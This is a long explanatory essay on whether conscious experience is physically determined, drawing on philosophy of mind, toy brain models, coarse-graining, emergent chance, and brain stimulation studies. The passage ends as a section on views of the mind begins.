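# Is Consciousness Deterministic? What the Evidence Shows and What Would Count as Proof

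## What it means to say that consciousness is deterministic

Determinism about consciousness is the view that earlier physical states and the laws of nature together fix every experience. It combines a claim about the physical world with a claim about how minds depend on brains. The claim about the physical world is ancient, though nobody gave it a mathematical form until the eighteenth century. Philosophers of mind took up the claim about minds and brains in its present form only in the 1970s.

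If consciousness is deterministic, the complete physical state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every detail of what a person experiences later. For example, a woman drinks a cup of black coffee at noon, and it tastes bitter and slightly burnt. On this view, given the same laws and the exact physical state of the world at six that morning, when she was asleep, the coffee could not have tasted slightly sweeter to her, and she could not have been too distracted to taste it. The claim covers the taste itself as well as the fact that she would drink coffee.

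### Experience, state and law

People use the word "consciousness" for several things. *Consciousness* (Sergent and de Vignemont, 2026) distinguishes whether a creature can be conscious at all, what overall state it is in (awake, asleep, in a coma), and whether a particular mental event is conscious. The woman was awake a minute before noon and a minute after, while the taste came and went. An experience, as meant here, is what it is like for someone to see, feel or think something. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), which held that an organism has conscious states only if there is something it is like to be that organism.

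This is usually called phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers contrast it with access consciousness, the availability of a mental state for reasoning, speech and the control of action. An experiment by George Sperling shows why the two might differ. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When asked for all the letters, they could report about four. But when a tone sounded after the letters had vanished, with its pitch indicating which row to report, they could report any row. Some philosophers conclude that people experience more than they can report. Sergent and de Vignemont note that this is still disputed, since the later tone may alter the perception itself. Either way, a claim about experience is not automatically a claim about reports, which are most of the evidence experimenters have.

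The classic statement of determinism comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and could analyse it all. With a single formula, it could then calculate the past and future motions of everything from the largest bodies to the lightest atom. Laplace included people in this account, writing that "the freest will" cannot act without a motive that determines it.

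Philosophers have since defined determinism without the imaginary calculator. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2023 edition), calls a world deterministic if the way things are at one time, given natural law, fixes everything that happens afterwards. "Fixes" means that a full description of the state at that time and a full statement of the laws together logically entail a full description of what follows, where entailment includes mathematical consequence.

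The "state" in this definition has to cover a very large region. Light and other influences keep arriving from outside any smaller region, so the state of the kitchen at six, or even of the whole Earth, is not enough to settle what happens in the kitchen at noon. If nothing travels faster than light, the state at six must cover a sphere six light-hours in radius, about 6.5 billion kilometres, which is farther than Pluto's average distance from the Sun. The description of the state must also be exact, and Hoefer reports an argument by Jenann Ismael that it must include a clause saying that nothing has been left out.

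It is harder to say what a law is. On one view, laws govern events and make them happen. On another, which goes back to David Hume, they are only the best summary of everything that ever happens, so the noon coffee is one of the events that make the laws what they are. The definition of determinism works with either view. But Nancy Cartwright, Bas van Fraassen and John Dupré, among others, hold that there are no universal and exceptionless laws, and if they are right, determinism is false.

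A second definition of determinism compares possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. Write S(w, t) for the state of world w at time t. Determinism holds if, for any two worlds w and v that share our laws, S(w, t) = S(v, t) at a single time t implies S(w, t′) = S(v, t′) at every other time t′. Kadri Vihvelin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), points out that this definition is stronger than the entailment definition, because a world that satisfies it also satisfies the entailment definition, but not the reverse. As written, it also means that the state at noon would fix earlier states as well as later ones.

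The formal definition of determinism is still being worked out. *Deterministic Theories* (2025) considers cases where the laws determine the pattern of the future but not which individual fills which place in it. For example, a law might require that one of two exactly similar people in exactly similar rooms will taste coffee, without determining which one. The two possible outcomes differ only in who tastes it, so the theory counts as deterministic on a weaker formal criterion but not on a stronger one. The choice of criterion hardly matters for real people, who always differ in some physical respect.

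### Four ideas that are easy to confuse with determinism

**Predictability.** A process can be deterministic even if nobody can predict it, because prediction also depends on what someone knows and can compute. A tossed coin is hard to predict, yet experimenters who control the throw precisely enough get the same result every time. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, note that the planets obeyed the law of gravitation long before anyone knew it. In some systems, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until forecasting fails, even though the laws are deterministic. Successful prediction is also weak evidence for determinism. A husband can predict that his wife will take her coffee black, and he would be right just as often in a world with plenty of chance in it. The intelligence Laplace imagined could predict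 everything in a deterministic world, but he thought that human beings would always remain "infinitely removed" from it.

**Fatalism.** A fatalist believes that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. On this view, the woman would have her bitter taste at noon whether or not she put the kettle on. Under determinism, she has the taste because she put the kettle on, and if her morning had gone differently, her experience at noon would have been different too. Some fatalists argue more subtly that nobody can do otherwise because statements about the future are already true. Vihvelin reports that philosophers generally reject this argument, because a statement can be true without being necessary.

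**The claim that everything has a cause.** If a colleague's virus gives the woman a cold, the virus caused the cold even if the same exposure, in exactly the same circumstances, might have left her well. In her 1971 inaugural lecture, *Causality and determination*, G. E. M. Anscombe argued that causation means an effect derives from its cause, not that the cause guarantees it. If she is right, every event could have a cause even if determinism is false. Laplace started from the axiom that nothing occurs without a cause, and inferred that a will that acted in one situation but not in an exactly similar one would be an effect without a cause. His argument looks weaker if Anscombe is right, because the inference assumes that causes guarantee their effects, which does not follow from the axiom.

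**Physicalism** is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. It neither implies determinism nor follows from it. A deterministic world could contain a nonphysical soul that responded to each pattern of nerve signals with one particular taste, by strict law and without exception. Determinism would be false in a wholly physical world if radium atoms decayed by pure chance, as they do in the textbook account of quantum mechanics. So an argument that the mind is nothing over and above the brain does not settle whether determinism is true.

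### The two claims that yield determined experience

The thesis about the coffee therefore needs two premises. One connects physical states at noon to experience at noon, and the other connects physical states at dawn to those at noon.

The first is the dependence thesis, the claim that experience cannot differ unless the physical state at that time also differs. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. *Supervenience* (2005), Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with a perfect forger whose copy of an El Greco matches the original molecule for molecule. El Greco did not paint the copy, and it would fetch less at auction, but its colours must be arranged as they are in the original because that arrangement depends on the molecules. Donald Davidson brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1970. Applied to the coffee,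 it means that if the physical facts at noon were duplicated exactly, the bitterness would be duplicated too. The reverse need not hold, since two people with somewhat different brains may have the same taste experience.

The claim that experience cannot differ without a physical difference has two readings. It may mean that the laws of nature forbid such a case, or that such a case is impossible under any laws. The debate over "zombies", imagined physical duplicates of people with no experience, concerns the second reading. For experience to be determined, only the first needs to hold, because determinism already takes the laws as given. That makes the premise much easier to accept. McLaughlin and Bennett observe that almost everyone, even a dualist who thinks the mind is a separate substance, accepts some version of it.

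Another question is how much of the physical world to include. Seeing a real cup and hallucinating one might involve identical brain activity, so whether someone is hallucinating depends on more than the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this kind of case to distinguish local dependence, on the thing itself (here, the brain), from global dependence, on the wider world. How coffee tastes is a better candidate for local dependence than whether there is really coffee in the cup. The entry also stresses that dependence in this sense means only that two things vary together and doesn't explain why they do.

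The second premise is determinism for the brain and its surroundings. It includes the surroundings because they affect the brain, as the kettle, the beans and the colleague's sneeze all do during the morning. If the state at six and the laws fix the state of the brain and its surroundings at noon, and that noon state fixes the taste, then the state at six and the laws fix the taste. The inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

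A weaker claim is easy to mistake for the second premise. In 1988 the philosopher Ted Honderich defended two theses much like the premises here. The first was that each type of mental event necessarily occurs together with some type of neural event, and the second was that neural events are the effects of standard causal sequences. Mark Balaguer (2009), in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, replied that someone who believes in chance in the brain can accept both. Honderich's evidence, he argued, showed that the brain is an ordinary physical system with no spooky influences acting on it, but such systems may have causes that only make their effects probable. The reply seems right, because causation doesn't require determinism. Honderich's second thesis can show that experience is determined only if "standard" means "deterministic", which is what needed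 to be proved.

### Weaker forms of determinism

Balaguer also sets out a series of deterministic theses, each narrower than the last. The narrowest concerns what he calls torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for two or more options, has no view about which is best, and picks one without settling the conflict. An example is ordering a cola when a root beer seemed just as good.

Most of the rungs have a weaker, "virtual" form. An event is virtually determined if chance exists but earlier conditions and the laws make one outcome overwhelmingly likely.

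| Thesis | What earlier events and the laws determine | Virtual form |
|---|---|---|
| Universal determinism | Every event, down to the smallest particle | Balaguer gives none |
| Macro-level determinism | Every large-scale event, whatever single particles do | One outcome is overwhelmingly likely for every large-scale event |
| Neural determinism | Every event in the nervous system | One outcome is overwhelmingly likely for every neural event |
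| Torn-decision determinism | Which option a person picks in every torn decision | One option is overwhelmingly likely in every torn decision |

Each strict thesis implies the ones beneath it, because torn decisions are neural events (Balaguer assumes a materialist view of the mind), neural events are large-scale events, and large-scale events are events. But refuting one thesis does not refute those beneath it. If one atom in a distant star decayed by pure chance, universal determinism would be false, but nothing would follow about anybody's brain. To refute all the theses, an opponent would have to find a torn decision that really could have gone either way, with no option strongly favoured. Hoefer similarly describes a world where a stray particle pops into existence once in a thousand years, somewhere in a vast volume of space. That world is not deterministic, but it is close enough that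 it would not reassure anyone worried about human action.

The virtual forms rely on averaging. Large things consist of enormous numbers of small ones, and the effects of independent random events tend to cancel out. Among a trillion independent fifty-fifty events, the share that go one way typically differs from a half by about one part in two million. But averaging fails when a single small event can set off a large one, as when a Geiger counter is wired to an alarm. Whether small random events in the brain mostly cancel out or are amplified in this way is an empirical question.

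A claim of virtual determinism is incomplete unless it names a time interval, because small chances of departing from the likeliest course of events add up. Laplace noticed that if a story passes through twenty witnesses in turn, each reliable nine times in ten, the chance that it arrives intact is less than one in eight. Similarly, suppose that in each of the 21,600 seconds between six o'clock and noon, the likeliest course of events has a probability of 0.9999, and that departures from it never get corrected. The chance that the world keeps to its likeliest course until noon is then only about 0.12. The figure for the taste of coffee could be far higher, because many departures would not affect the taste and bodies correct a good many disturbances. Still, someone can hold that the brain's state a second before noon all but guarantees the taste, and deny that its state at six o'clock did.

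No thesis in this hierarchy is specifically about whether experience is determined. Neural determinism would imply that it is, provided that experience depends on the brain alone. Torn-decision determinism would not imply this, because it covers only decisions, and an experience such as tasting coffee is not a decision. Balaguer concludes that there are no good arguments for or against any of the theses from the macro level down, whether strict or virtual.

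### Why the free will debate supplies most of the arguments

Balaguer wrote about torn decisions because he was defending a view of free will, and most of the literature on determinism has a similar origin. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even in a deterministic world. Libertarians, in this non-political sense, hold that free will and determinism exclude each other and that people do have free will, so some choices must be undetermined. Sceptics deny that people have free will. Some think determinism is true, or nearly true, and rules it out, while others think free will is impossible whatever the laws of nature are. Allori and Bricmont set out the argument behind much of the dispute: determinism is true; people act freely only if they control their actions; if determinism is true, they have no such control; therefore nobody is free. Libertarians attack the first premise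 and compatibilists usually the third, so people who were mainly interested in choice came to care whether determinism is true. They looked for evidence in finger movements and decisions between two drinks, and much less often in tastes, colours and pains. That evidence is still usable, but even proof that every choice is determined would leave open whether other experiences, such as the taste of the coffee, could have been different.

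## How laws for the brain carry over to experience

A proof that the brain is deterministic would apply to experiences such as tastes and colours only through their link to physical states. The implications are easier to see if we write both the brain's dynamics and this link as functions, which are rules that give exactly one output for each input.

Let S be the set of possible physical states of a person's brain, together with any surroundings that can affect it during the period in question. The dynamics, T, maps each state in S to the state one time step later. The link, E, maps each state to the experience the person has in that state. E is the dependence thesis in mathematical form. *The metaphysical neutrality of cognitive science* (Chen and Yoshimi, 2023) proves that such a function exists exactly when no two physically identical people differ mentally. The function can assign a blank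 value to dreamless sleep and the same experience to many physical states.

If T and E are both functions, the present state s leads to one next state, T(s), and that state has one experience, E(T(s)), so s fixes the next experience. The same reasoning works over any number of steps. The experience of the noon coffee follows from the state at six o'clock by applying T once for each step in between and then applying E to the result. Yoshimi (2011), in *Phenomenology and Connectionism*, had already used a function of this kind to derive the dynamics of consciousness from those of neural activity.

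The derivation works under both physicalism and dualism, but it requires E to be a function. Whether real brains have such an E is a separate question.

### Earlier experience need not fix later experience

Even if the brain is deterministic, experiences need not follow one another by a law of their own. A brain with only four possible states is enough to show this.

| State | Experience | Next state | Next experience |
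|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 3 | Green |
| 2 | Red | 1 | Red |
| 3 | Green | 2 | Red |
| 4 | Green | 4 | Green |

Both T and E are functions here, so every state fixes all later experiences. But green follows red if the brain is in state 1, and red follows red if it is in state 2. A person who knew only that they were seeing red could not predict what they would see next, even with perfect knowledge of the laws. So if the same feeling leads to one thought on Monday and another on Tuesday, that is not evidence against determinism, because the feeling may have come from a different physical state each day.

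In this example, remembering the previous colour solves the problem, because any two colours in a row determine the third. Two reds, for instance, can only mean state 2 followed by state 1, so green must come next. But memory does not always help. In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) describe a deterministic rule whose coarse record can be any sequence of two symbols, like the tosses of a fair coin, so no finite stretch of the record determines the next entry.

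### Orderly experience from a random brain

Experience can also be deterministic when the brain is not. Suppose the four states keep their colours, but states 1 and 2 each go to 3 or 4 at random, and 3 and 4 each go to 1 or 2 at random. Every step is now indeterministic, so ten steps from state 1 can follow any of 1,024 equally likely paths, but on every path the colours alternate red, green, red, green. *Software in the natural world* (2024), a paper on how large-scale processes can have a dynamics of their own, includes a similar coarse description that alternates between two values with probability 1.

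This example shows that experience can be determined even if the brain is not. Finding real chance in the brain would refute a premise of the argument, but an opponent would still have to show that the chance affects what someone feels.

List and Pivato give a general method for constructing such cases. They start with any deterministic system and add to each of its states a 0 or 1 that changes at random and affects nothing else. The enlarged system is indeterministic, but ignoring the extra digit recovers the original deterministic system. They offer this only to prove that such cases are possible, and randomness in a real brain is unlikely to be so isolated from everything else.

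A random event in the brain can have no effect on experience at first but change it later. Suppose state 1 goes at random to 3 or 4, as before, but 3 always leads back to 1 and 4 always stays at 4. Someone in state 1 is certain to see green next. After that, they see red if the brain went to 3 and green again if it went to 4. For experience to be determined over a whole morning, the random differences would have to have no effect on it at every later step.

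### When a coarse description inherits determinism

Physical states that correspond to the same experience form a cell. The red cell contains states 1 and 2, and the green cell contains 3 and 4. Experience has a deterministic dynamics of its own if, for every cell, all the states in it go to a single cell, which may be a different one. In symbols, if E(s) = E(s′), then E(T(s)) = E(T(s′)). There is then a function D, from experiences to experiences, such that D(E(s)) = E(T(s)) for every s.

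*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) states the condition as an equality between two procedures. The first is to let the detailed system evolve and then describe the result coarsely. The second is to describe the starting state coarsely and then apply the large-scale rule. If the results agree for a single step, they agree for any finite number of steps. The table above fails the condition because states 1 and 2 look the same from inside but go to different cells.

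Of the 256 ways to assign a next state to each of four states, 64 satisfy the condition, or one in four. With ten red states and ten green ones, the share falls to one in 262,144. These figures suggest that if experiences followed strict laws of their own, that would need an explanation. They are not probabilities for real brains, because evolution and learning have shaped brain dynamics.

A similar condition applies when the dynamics are random. A process is Markov if the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present state. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out a theorem of Kemeny and Snell, which states that a coarse description of a finite Markov process is itself Markov for every starting distribution if and only if it is "strongly lumpable". This means that all the states in a cell have the same total probability of moving into any given cell. For example,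 suppose state 1 goes to 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise to 2, while state 2 goes to 4 with probability 0.7 and otherwise to 1. Both red states then have a 0.7 chance of leading to green, so the chance that green comes next doesn't depend on which red state the brain is in. The alternating colours are the special case in which every such total is 0 or 1. *Software in the natural world* notes that most coarse descriptions of a Markov process are not Markov.

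The same condition matters for experiments, because a description of the brain alone is a coarse description of the brain and its surroundings. Even in a deterministic world, two people with identical brains may differ a minute later because only one of them was near a colleague who was about to sneeze. Recordings from part of a brain leave out still more, so when similar recordings precede different experiences, the cause may be something nobody measured.

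### List and Pivato on emergent chance

In the deterministic four-state brain, someone who sees red may see either colour next. Philosophers have debated in general terms whether this kind of openness is real chance or only ignorance of the physical state.

List and Pivato argue that it can be real chance. They first show how determinism can disappear when the description becomes coarser. Their example has five deterministic paths through the real numbers. Rounded to the nearest whole number, all five are identical up to the ninth time step and then separate. So at the level of whole numbers, a single past has several possible futures.

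Branching alone doesn't establish chance, so List and Pivato start from an argument against their view. In *Deterministic Chance?* (2007), Jonathan Schaffer argued that only a function whose values are all 0 or 1 can play the role of chance in a deterministic world. He based this on how chance relates to rational belief, possibility and the laws of nature, among other things. For example, someone who learns that an event has a 50% chance should be 50% confident that it will happen, whatever else they know about the past. But in a deterministic world, someone who knew the whole past could infer whether the event will happen.

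List and Pivato accept most of Schaffer's conditions, replace the one about causation, and agree that chances between 0 and 1 cannot exist at a deterministic level. But they apply the conditions to each level separately. At the level of whole numbers, "the whole past" means the past described in whole numbers, which leaves several futures open, so all the conditions can hold for chances between 0 and 1. They consider it a category mistake to judge a higher-level chance by lower-level facts. Luke Glynn had defended level-relative chances earlier, in *Deterministic Chance* (2010), but he kept the detailed histories, whereas List and Pivato replace them with coarser ones.

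List and Pivato also propose a test for whether a probability reflects only ignorance. It does if complete knowledge of the past, at the level in question, would turn it into 0 or 1. For example, if a gambler has thrown two dice behind a screen, an onlooker gives a probability of 1/36 to a pair of ones, and removing the screen would show whether it came up. A pair of ones on the next throw also has a probability of 1/36, but no knowledge of which faces came up in past throws would settle whether it will happen. List and Pivato treat human behaviour in the same way, arguing that even if neurons determine every crime, the police have to treat future patterns of crime in a city as a matter of objective chance.

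A critic could object that the next throw differs from the hidden one only in what the onlooker would need to find out. Someone who knew the exact position and speed of every particle involved could predict the next throw. List and Pivato reply that a critic who attributes both probabilities to ignorance can no longer tell the two cases apart. This seems too strong, because the critic can say that removing a screen would end the ignorance about the hidden throw, while only microscopic knowledge would end it about the next one. The charge of a category mistake is also doubtful, because "a pair of ones" picks out a set of microscopic histories, and it makes sense to ask whether the actual history belongs to that set.

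Others reject the whole approach. McCoy (2019), in *No Chances in a Deterministic World*, argues that chance is incompatible with deterministic laws, and that the probabilities in classical statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of particles, give no reason to think otherwise. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, disputes List's related account of free will. Using a simple probabilistic model based on assumptions List is committed to, he argues that an agent cannot do otherwise if the physical level is deterministic.

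List's best argument may be the one in his blog post *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. He argues that if the best explanations of something need certain properties, and those properties fit with the rest of science, we have good reason to count them as real. People accept that markets and the weather are real on these grounds. But a critic can accept that psychology will always need probabilities and still deny that they are chances in Schaffer's sense.

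The thesis that earlier *physical* states fix experience does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because List and Pivato do not deny that a deterministic lower level fixes what happens at the higher one. If they are right, a science that described people only by their experiences might contain real chances, but the physical state at six o'clock would still allow only one taste at noon.

### When the link itself is a matter of chance

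So far E has been a function, but a physical state might instead fix only the probabilities of various experiences. Jaegwon Kim considered this possibility in passing in 2006 and 2013, and asked that the probabilities be stable and grounded in lower-level laws. *What is Stochastic Supervenience?* (Zhang, 2025) formalizes the idea by mapping each physical state to a probability distribution. An ordinary function is the limiting case in which all the probability falls on one outcome.

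Suppose each state of the deterministic four-state brain gives its usual colour nine times in ten and the other colour otherwise. From state 1, the brain is certain to go to state 3. The person will then probably see green, but has one chance in ten of seeing red, and nothing physical determines which. The dependence thesis is false in this case, so experience would not be determined even though the brain is deterministic.

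A link could also seem to involve chance only because the physical states are described too coarsely. For example, "state 3" might cover ten finer states, nine that always give green and one that always gives red. By Zhang's criterion, the chance is real if the probabilities still lie between 0 and 1 once the description is as fine as the laws allow. The criterion is clear, but nobody can describe a living brain that finely.

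Chen and Yoshimi suggest a more practical test, in which researchers put someone in a quiet room and repeatedly ask what they hear. The person might occasionally report a tone although nothing relevant has changed in their auditory cortex. If E is a function, measurement and reporting errors should account for all of these reports. Researchers can estimate how often such errors occur, and a higher rate of reports would favour a chancy link. Chen and Yoshimi admit that many sources of noise would complicate the experiment, and that a small amount of chance in the link would be harder to detect.

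A further difficulty is that, if the brain is deterministic, reports cannot reveal whether the same physical state can produce different experiences. A spoken report is a physical event, so the earlier physical state fixes it. If the same state produced an experience of green on one occasion and red on another, the person would say the same word both times. The test can work only if the experience affects the report. But then the same physical state could lead to different words, depending on which experience occurred, and the physical dynamics would not be deterministic.

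The plausibility of a probabilistic link between brain and experience depends on what experience is. If an experience is a physical process in the brain, the link cannot be probabilistic, because the two are the same thing. Chen and Yoshimi therefore think a probabilistic link fits best with dualism, where communication between mind and brain might be noisy or delayed, although dualism is also consistent with a strict link.

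The table gives the possible combinations, assuming that any chance in the link affects states the brain actually reaches.

| Physical dynamics (T) | Link to experience (E) | Do earlier physical states fix experience? | Four-state example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Strict | Yes | 1 goes to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1, and 4 stays at 4 |
| Chancy, but the random differences never affect experience | Strict | Yes | Red states go at random to 3 or 4, green states to 1 or 2 |
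| Chancy, and some random differences affect experience | Strict | No | State 1 goes at random to 2 (red) or 3 (green) |
| Deterministic | Chancy | No | State 1 always goes to 3, which gives green nine times in ten |
| Chancy | Chancy | No | State 1 goes at random to 3 or 4, and each gives green nine times in ten |

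## Whether the state of the brain fixes the experience

Experience can be deterministic only if the same physical state never comes with two different experiences. Experiments show that changing the brain changes what people feel, but they cannot show that the same physical state always comes with the same experience, so philosophers have also tried to argue for this from physics.

### What happens to experience when the brain changes

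Brain damage can disturb one kind of experience and spare others. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) note that damage towards the back of the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, tends to cause problems with pain, temperature and other sensations, while damage towards the front more often disturbs emotion, motivation and language. They also mention a report of feelings that survived extensive damage to the front of the insula on both sides, so feelings cannot depend on that region alone.

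Electrical stimulation gives better evidence than injury because the experimenter chooses where and when to intervene. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Researchers can then pass a weak current between two neighbouring contacts and ask the patient what they feel. Parvizi and colleagues did this with 342 pairs of contacts in the insulas of 50 patients. About half the pairs (51%) produced an experience the patient could report, with a higher rate at the back of the insula (67%) than at the front (32%). Patients felt tingling, pain, warmth or nausea, and five felt anxious, but none felt cold. The researchers counted a report only if the experience occurred with real but not sham stimulation, recurred when they stimulated the same place again, and grew stronger as the current increased.

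*Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied similar rules to 660 sites in 63 patients, on the inner surfaces of the two hemispheres. About 16% of the sites produced a sensation or movement in a particular part of the body. Another 13% produced something more complex, such as a feeling of floating in space, or foreboding mixed with a feeling of being strong enough to face what was coming. Sites only millimetres apart could produce very different experiences, or none. Parvizi is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent, but the basic finding is old. *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* lists flashes of light, human voices and feelings of falling or flying among the known effects of stimulation.

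Anaesthetics affect experience as a whole. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* analyses data from volunteers who became unresponsive under propofol, xenon or ketamine. After the volunteers woke, researchers asked whether they remembered any thoughts, dreams, images or emotions. Those given propofol or xenon recalled no experience, while everyone given ketamine described vivid, emotionally intense experiences with a coherent story.

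Researchers can also infer what someone is seeing from their brain activity. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes to 256 people. For patients with electrodes inside the skull, they trained a program to tell faces from objects using recordings made when the pictures did not matter to the patient's task, then tested it on recordings made when they did. Guessing would be right half the time, but the program was right more than 95% of the time with signals from the back of the cortex and about 70% of the time with signals from the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

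### What the experiments establish

Decoding shows that brain activity and experience vary together. This alone is weak evidence that one depends on the other, because the picture on the screen could affect both. All the pictures that Ferrante and colleagues used were clearly visible, so the experience changed whenever the picture did. A program that detected only the picture's effects on the brain would have done as well as theirs. Their program also only had to distinguish faces from objects, not read every detail of an experience.

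Stimulation removes this problem because nothing in the room changes when the researcher switches on the current, and the sham trials rule out the patient's expectations as the cause. So brain activity affects experience rather than merely accompanying it.

The experiments show that some changes in the brain change experience, but they don't establish the dependence thesis, which is that experience *never* differs unless something physical differs. Suppose the taste of coffee depends on both the state of the brain and a nonphysical factor X. In the same brain state, the coffee tastes bitter if X is 0 and slightly sweet if X is 1. Whatever the value of X, damage to the right area would still abolish the taste, propofol would still abolish all experience, and a current in the insula would still feel warm. Every result so far would be the same, even though the dependence thesis would be false.

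A direct test would put someone in exactly the same physical state twice and compare the two experiences. Nobody can do this, and repeatedly stimulating the brain is only a rough substitute. According to *Evoking artificial speech perception through invasive brain stimulation for brain-computer interfaces*, stimulating the same site in the same patient at different times may produce different perceptions. This is compatible with the state of the brain fixing the experience, because the rest of the brain will have changed in the meantime. But the two studies by Parvizi's group cannot show that the same stimulation always feels the same, because the researchers discarded responses that did not recur.

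The experiments can still support the thesis indirectly. If X mattered much, some differences in experience should remain unexplained however closely researchers looked at the brain. Lyu and colleagues found that the location of a stimulated site did not fully explain what patients felt, but its connections to other regions explained more. Stimulation tended to produce a bodily experience at sites connected to the back of the insula, while stimulating neighbouring sites without that connection had no reported effect. Each such finding makes it somewhat more likely that the remaining differences also have physical explanations, though nobody has come close to explaining all of them.

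All these tests are also limited because experimenters measure experience through reports. A doctor watching the volunteers under ketamine might have concluded that they were experiencing nothing, and only their later reports showed otherwise. The volunteers given propofol may have had no experiences, or may have forgotten them. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* shortened the interval between experience and report by waking people several times during propofol sedation. Some of them did report experiences, but even they had to rely on memory.

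### The argument from causal closure

The philosophical argument for dependence starts from the claim that the physical world is causally closed. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, defines closure as the thesis that whenever a physical effect has a sufficient immediate cause, it has one that is physical. "Sufficient" means that the physical cause needs no nonphysical help. "Immediate" rules out a chain in which a physical event affects a nonphysical mind, which then affects the brain. The argument has three premises:

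1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. Experiences have physical effects. For example, the woman says "this is bitter" because the coffee tastes bitter to her.
3. These effects do not routinely have two independent sufficient causes, one mental and one physical.

If all three are true, experiences must be physical or consist of physical events. Duplicating the physical facts would then duplicate the experience, as the dependence thesis requires.

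Someone could reject the third premise, since an effect sometimes has two sufficient causes. Papineau's example is a man who is shot and struck by lightning at the same moment. But such coincidences are rare. If every deliberate movement had two independent causes, something would have to ensure they always occurred together, and nobody has suggested a plausible mechanism.

Closure does not imply determinism, and *Causal Stance* (2026) criticizes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim for equating the two. On the textbook reading of quantum mechanics, some physical events are random, so Papineau's version of closure requires only that physical causes fix the chances of those events. A nonphysical mind that influenced which random event occurred would presumably change those chances, so it would still violate closure. Physical randomness by itself is compatible with closure. The argument therefore supports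 a strict link between brain and experience but gives no reason to think the brain is deterministic.

Papineau's case for closure is historical. René Descartes thought that physics conserves the "amount of motion", which is mass times speed, regardless of direction. A mind could then steer particles in the brain without breaking any law, as long as it didn't change their speed. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz showed that the conserved quantity depends on direction too, and that the physics of colliding particles rules out such steering. Isaac Newton's physics allowed it again, because it included forces as well as collisions and did not limit the kinds of force. Some of his followers believed in special mental and vital forces.

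In the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists concluded that all forces conserve the total of kinetic and potential energy. Mental forces could still exist, but only if they conserved this total too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) infers that they would have to follow strict deterministic laws. That seems too strong. When two balls collide without losing kinetic energy, the conservation of energy and momentum gives four equations for the six numbers that describe their final velocities, so the direction in which they separate remains open. A law could make this direction random and still conserve energy and momentum in every collision.

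The final step came from biology during the twentieth century, when physiologists learned in detail how nerve cells and other cells work and found nothing that needed more than ordinary physical and chemical forces. Papineau considers this the most important evidence for closure. The argument is inductive, so its strength depends on how likely physiologists were to notice an exception. They would probably have noticed a mental force that regularly made neurons fire, but they could easily have missed one that only occasionally changed the outcome of a finely balanced event.

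### Does energy conservation rule out a nonphysical mind?

Many philosophers have hoped for something stronger than induction. Daniel Dennett argued that a nonphysical mind has no energy to transfer, so it could not change the path of any particle in the brain without violating the conservation of energy. In *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, Cucu and Pitts (2019) reconstruct the argument with two premises: if nonphysical minds influenced brains, energy conservation would fail in brains, and energy conservation holds in brains as a matter of physical necessity. The conclusion is that nonphysical minds do not influence brains.

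Conservation here means that any change in the energy inside a region equals the net amount that crosses the region's boundary. The brain's energy can still vary, because the brain continually exchanges energy with its surroundings.

Cucu and Pitts accept the first premise and reject the second. They rely on Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem and its converse. For theories of the kind they consider, energy is conserved exactly when the laws are the same at all times, and momentum is conserved exactly when the laws are the same at all places. If a mind acted on a brain at some times and not at others, the physical laws there would not be the same at all times, and the usual reason to expect conservation would no longer apply. So anyone who insists that conservation must hold in the brain is assuming that no outside mind acts on it. Conservation would still hold everywhere else.

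The philosopher E. J. Lowe suggested that minds might act by slightly changing the constants of nature, and hoped that this would avoid creating energy. Consider a spring of stiffness k, which stores an energy of ½kx² when stretched by a length x. If a mind raised the stiffness by Δk while the spring was stretched, the stored energy would increase by ½Δk·x², although none had flowed in. Against Lowe, Cucu and Pitts derive a similar result for a simple physical field φ with a constant k that a mind can alter. Energy appears at each point at the rate ½φ²·∂k/∂t, which is zero wherever k stays the same.

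Other dualists have proposed that the mind takes energy from one place and puts an equal amount somewhere else, keeping the total the same. This also fails, because modern physics requires energy to be conserved in every region, not just overall. Cucu and Pitts advise dualists to accept that energy is not conserved where minds act.

*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* suggests a way for a nonphysical cause to act without affecting energy. Imagine a billiard ball is rolling towards a pocket and a nonphysical substance is about to stop it. A second nonphysical substance blocks the first, and the ball rolls in. The second substance made a difference to what happened, yet every physical event and transfer of energy is the same as it would be in a purely physical world. The example shows that the physical facts do not logically entail closure. It gives no reason to believe that closure is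 false, because it depends on a hidden obstacle that never has any visible effect.

The energy argument therefore fails as a proof. Only experiments can show whether energy appears or disappears in brains without a physical source, and Cucu and Pitts agree that a good objection to interaction would have to come from studying the brain. That leaves physiological evidence as the main support for closure.

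### What different views of the mind imply

Philosophers who accept the same experiments still disagree about what experience is. This matters less for determinism than one might expect.

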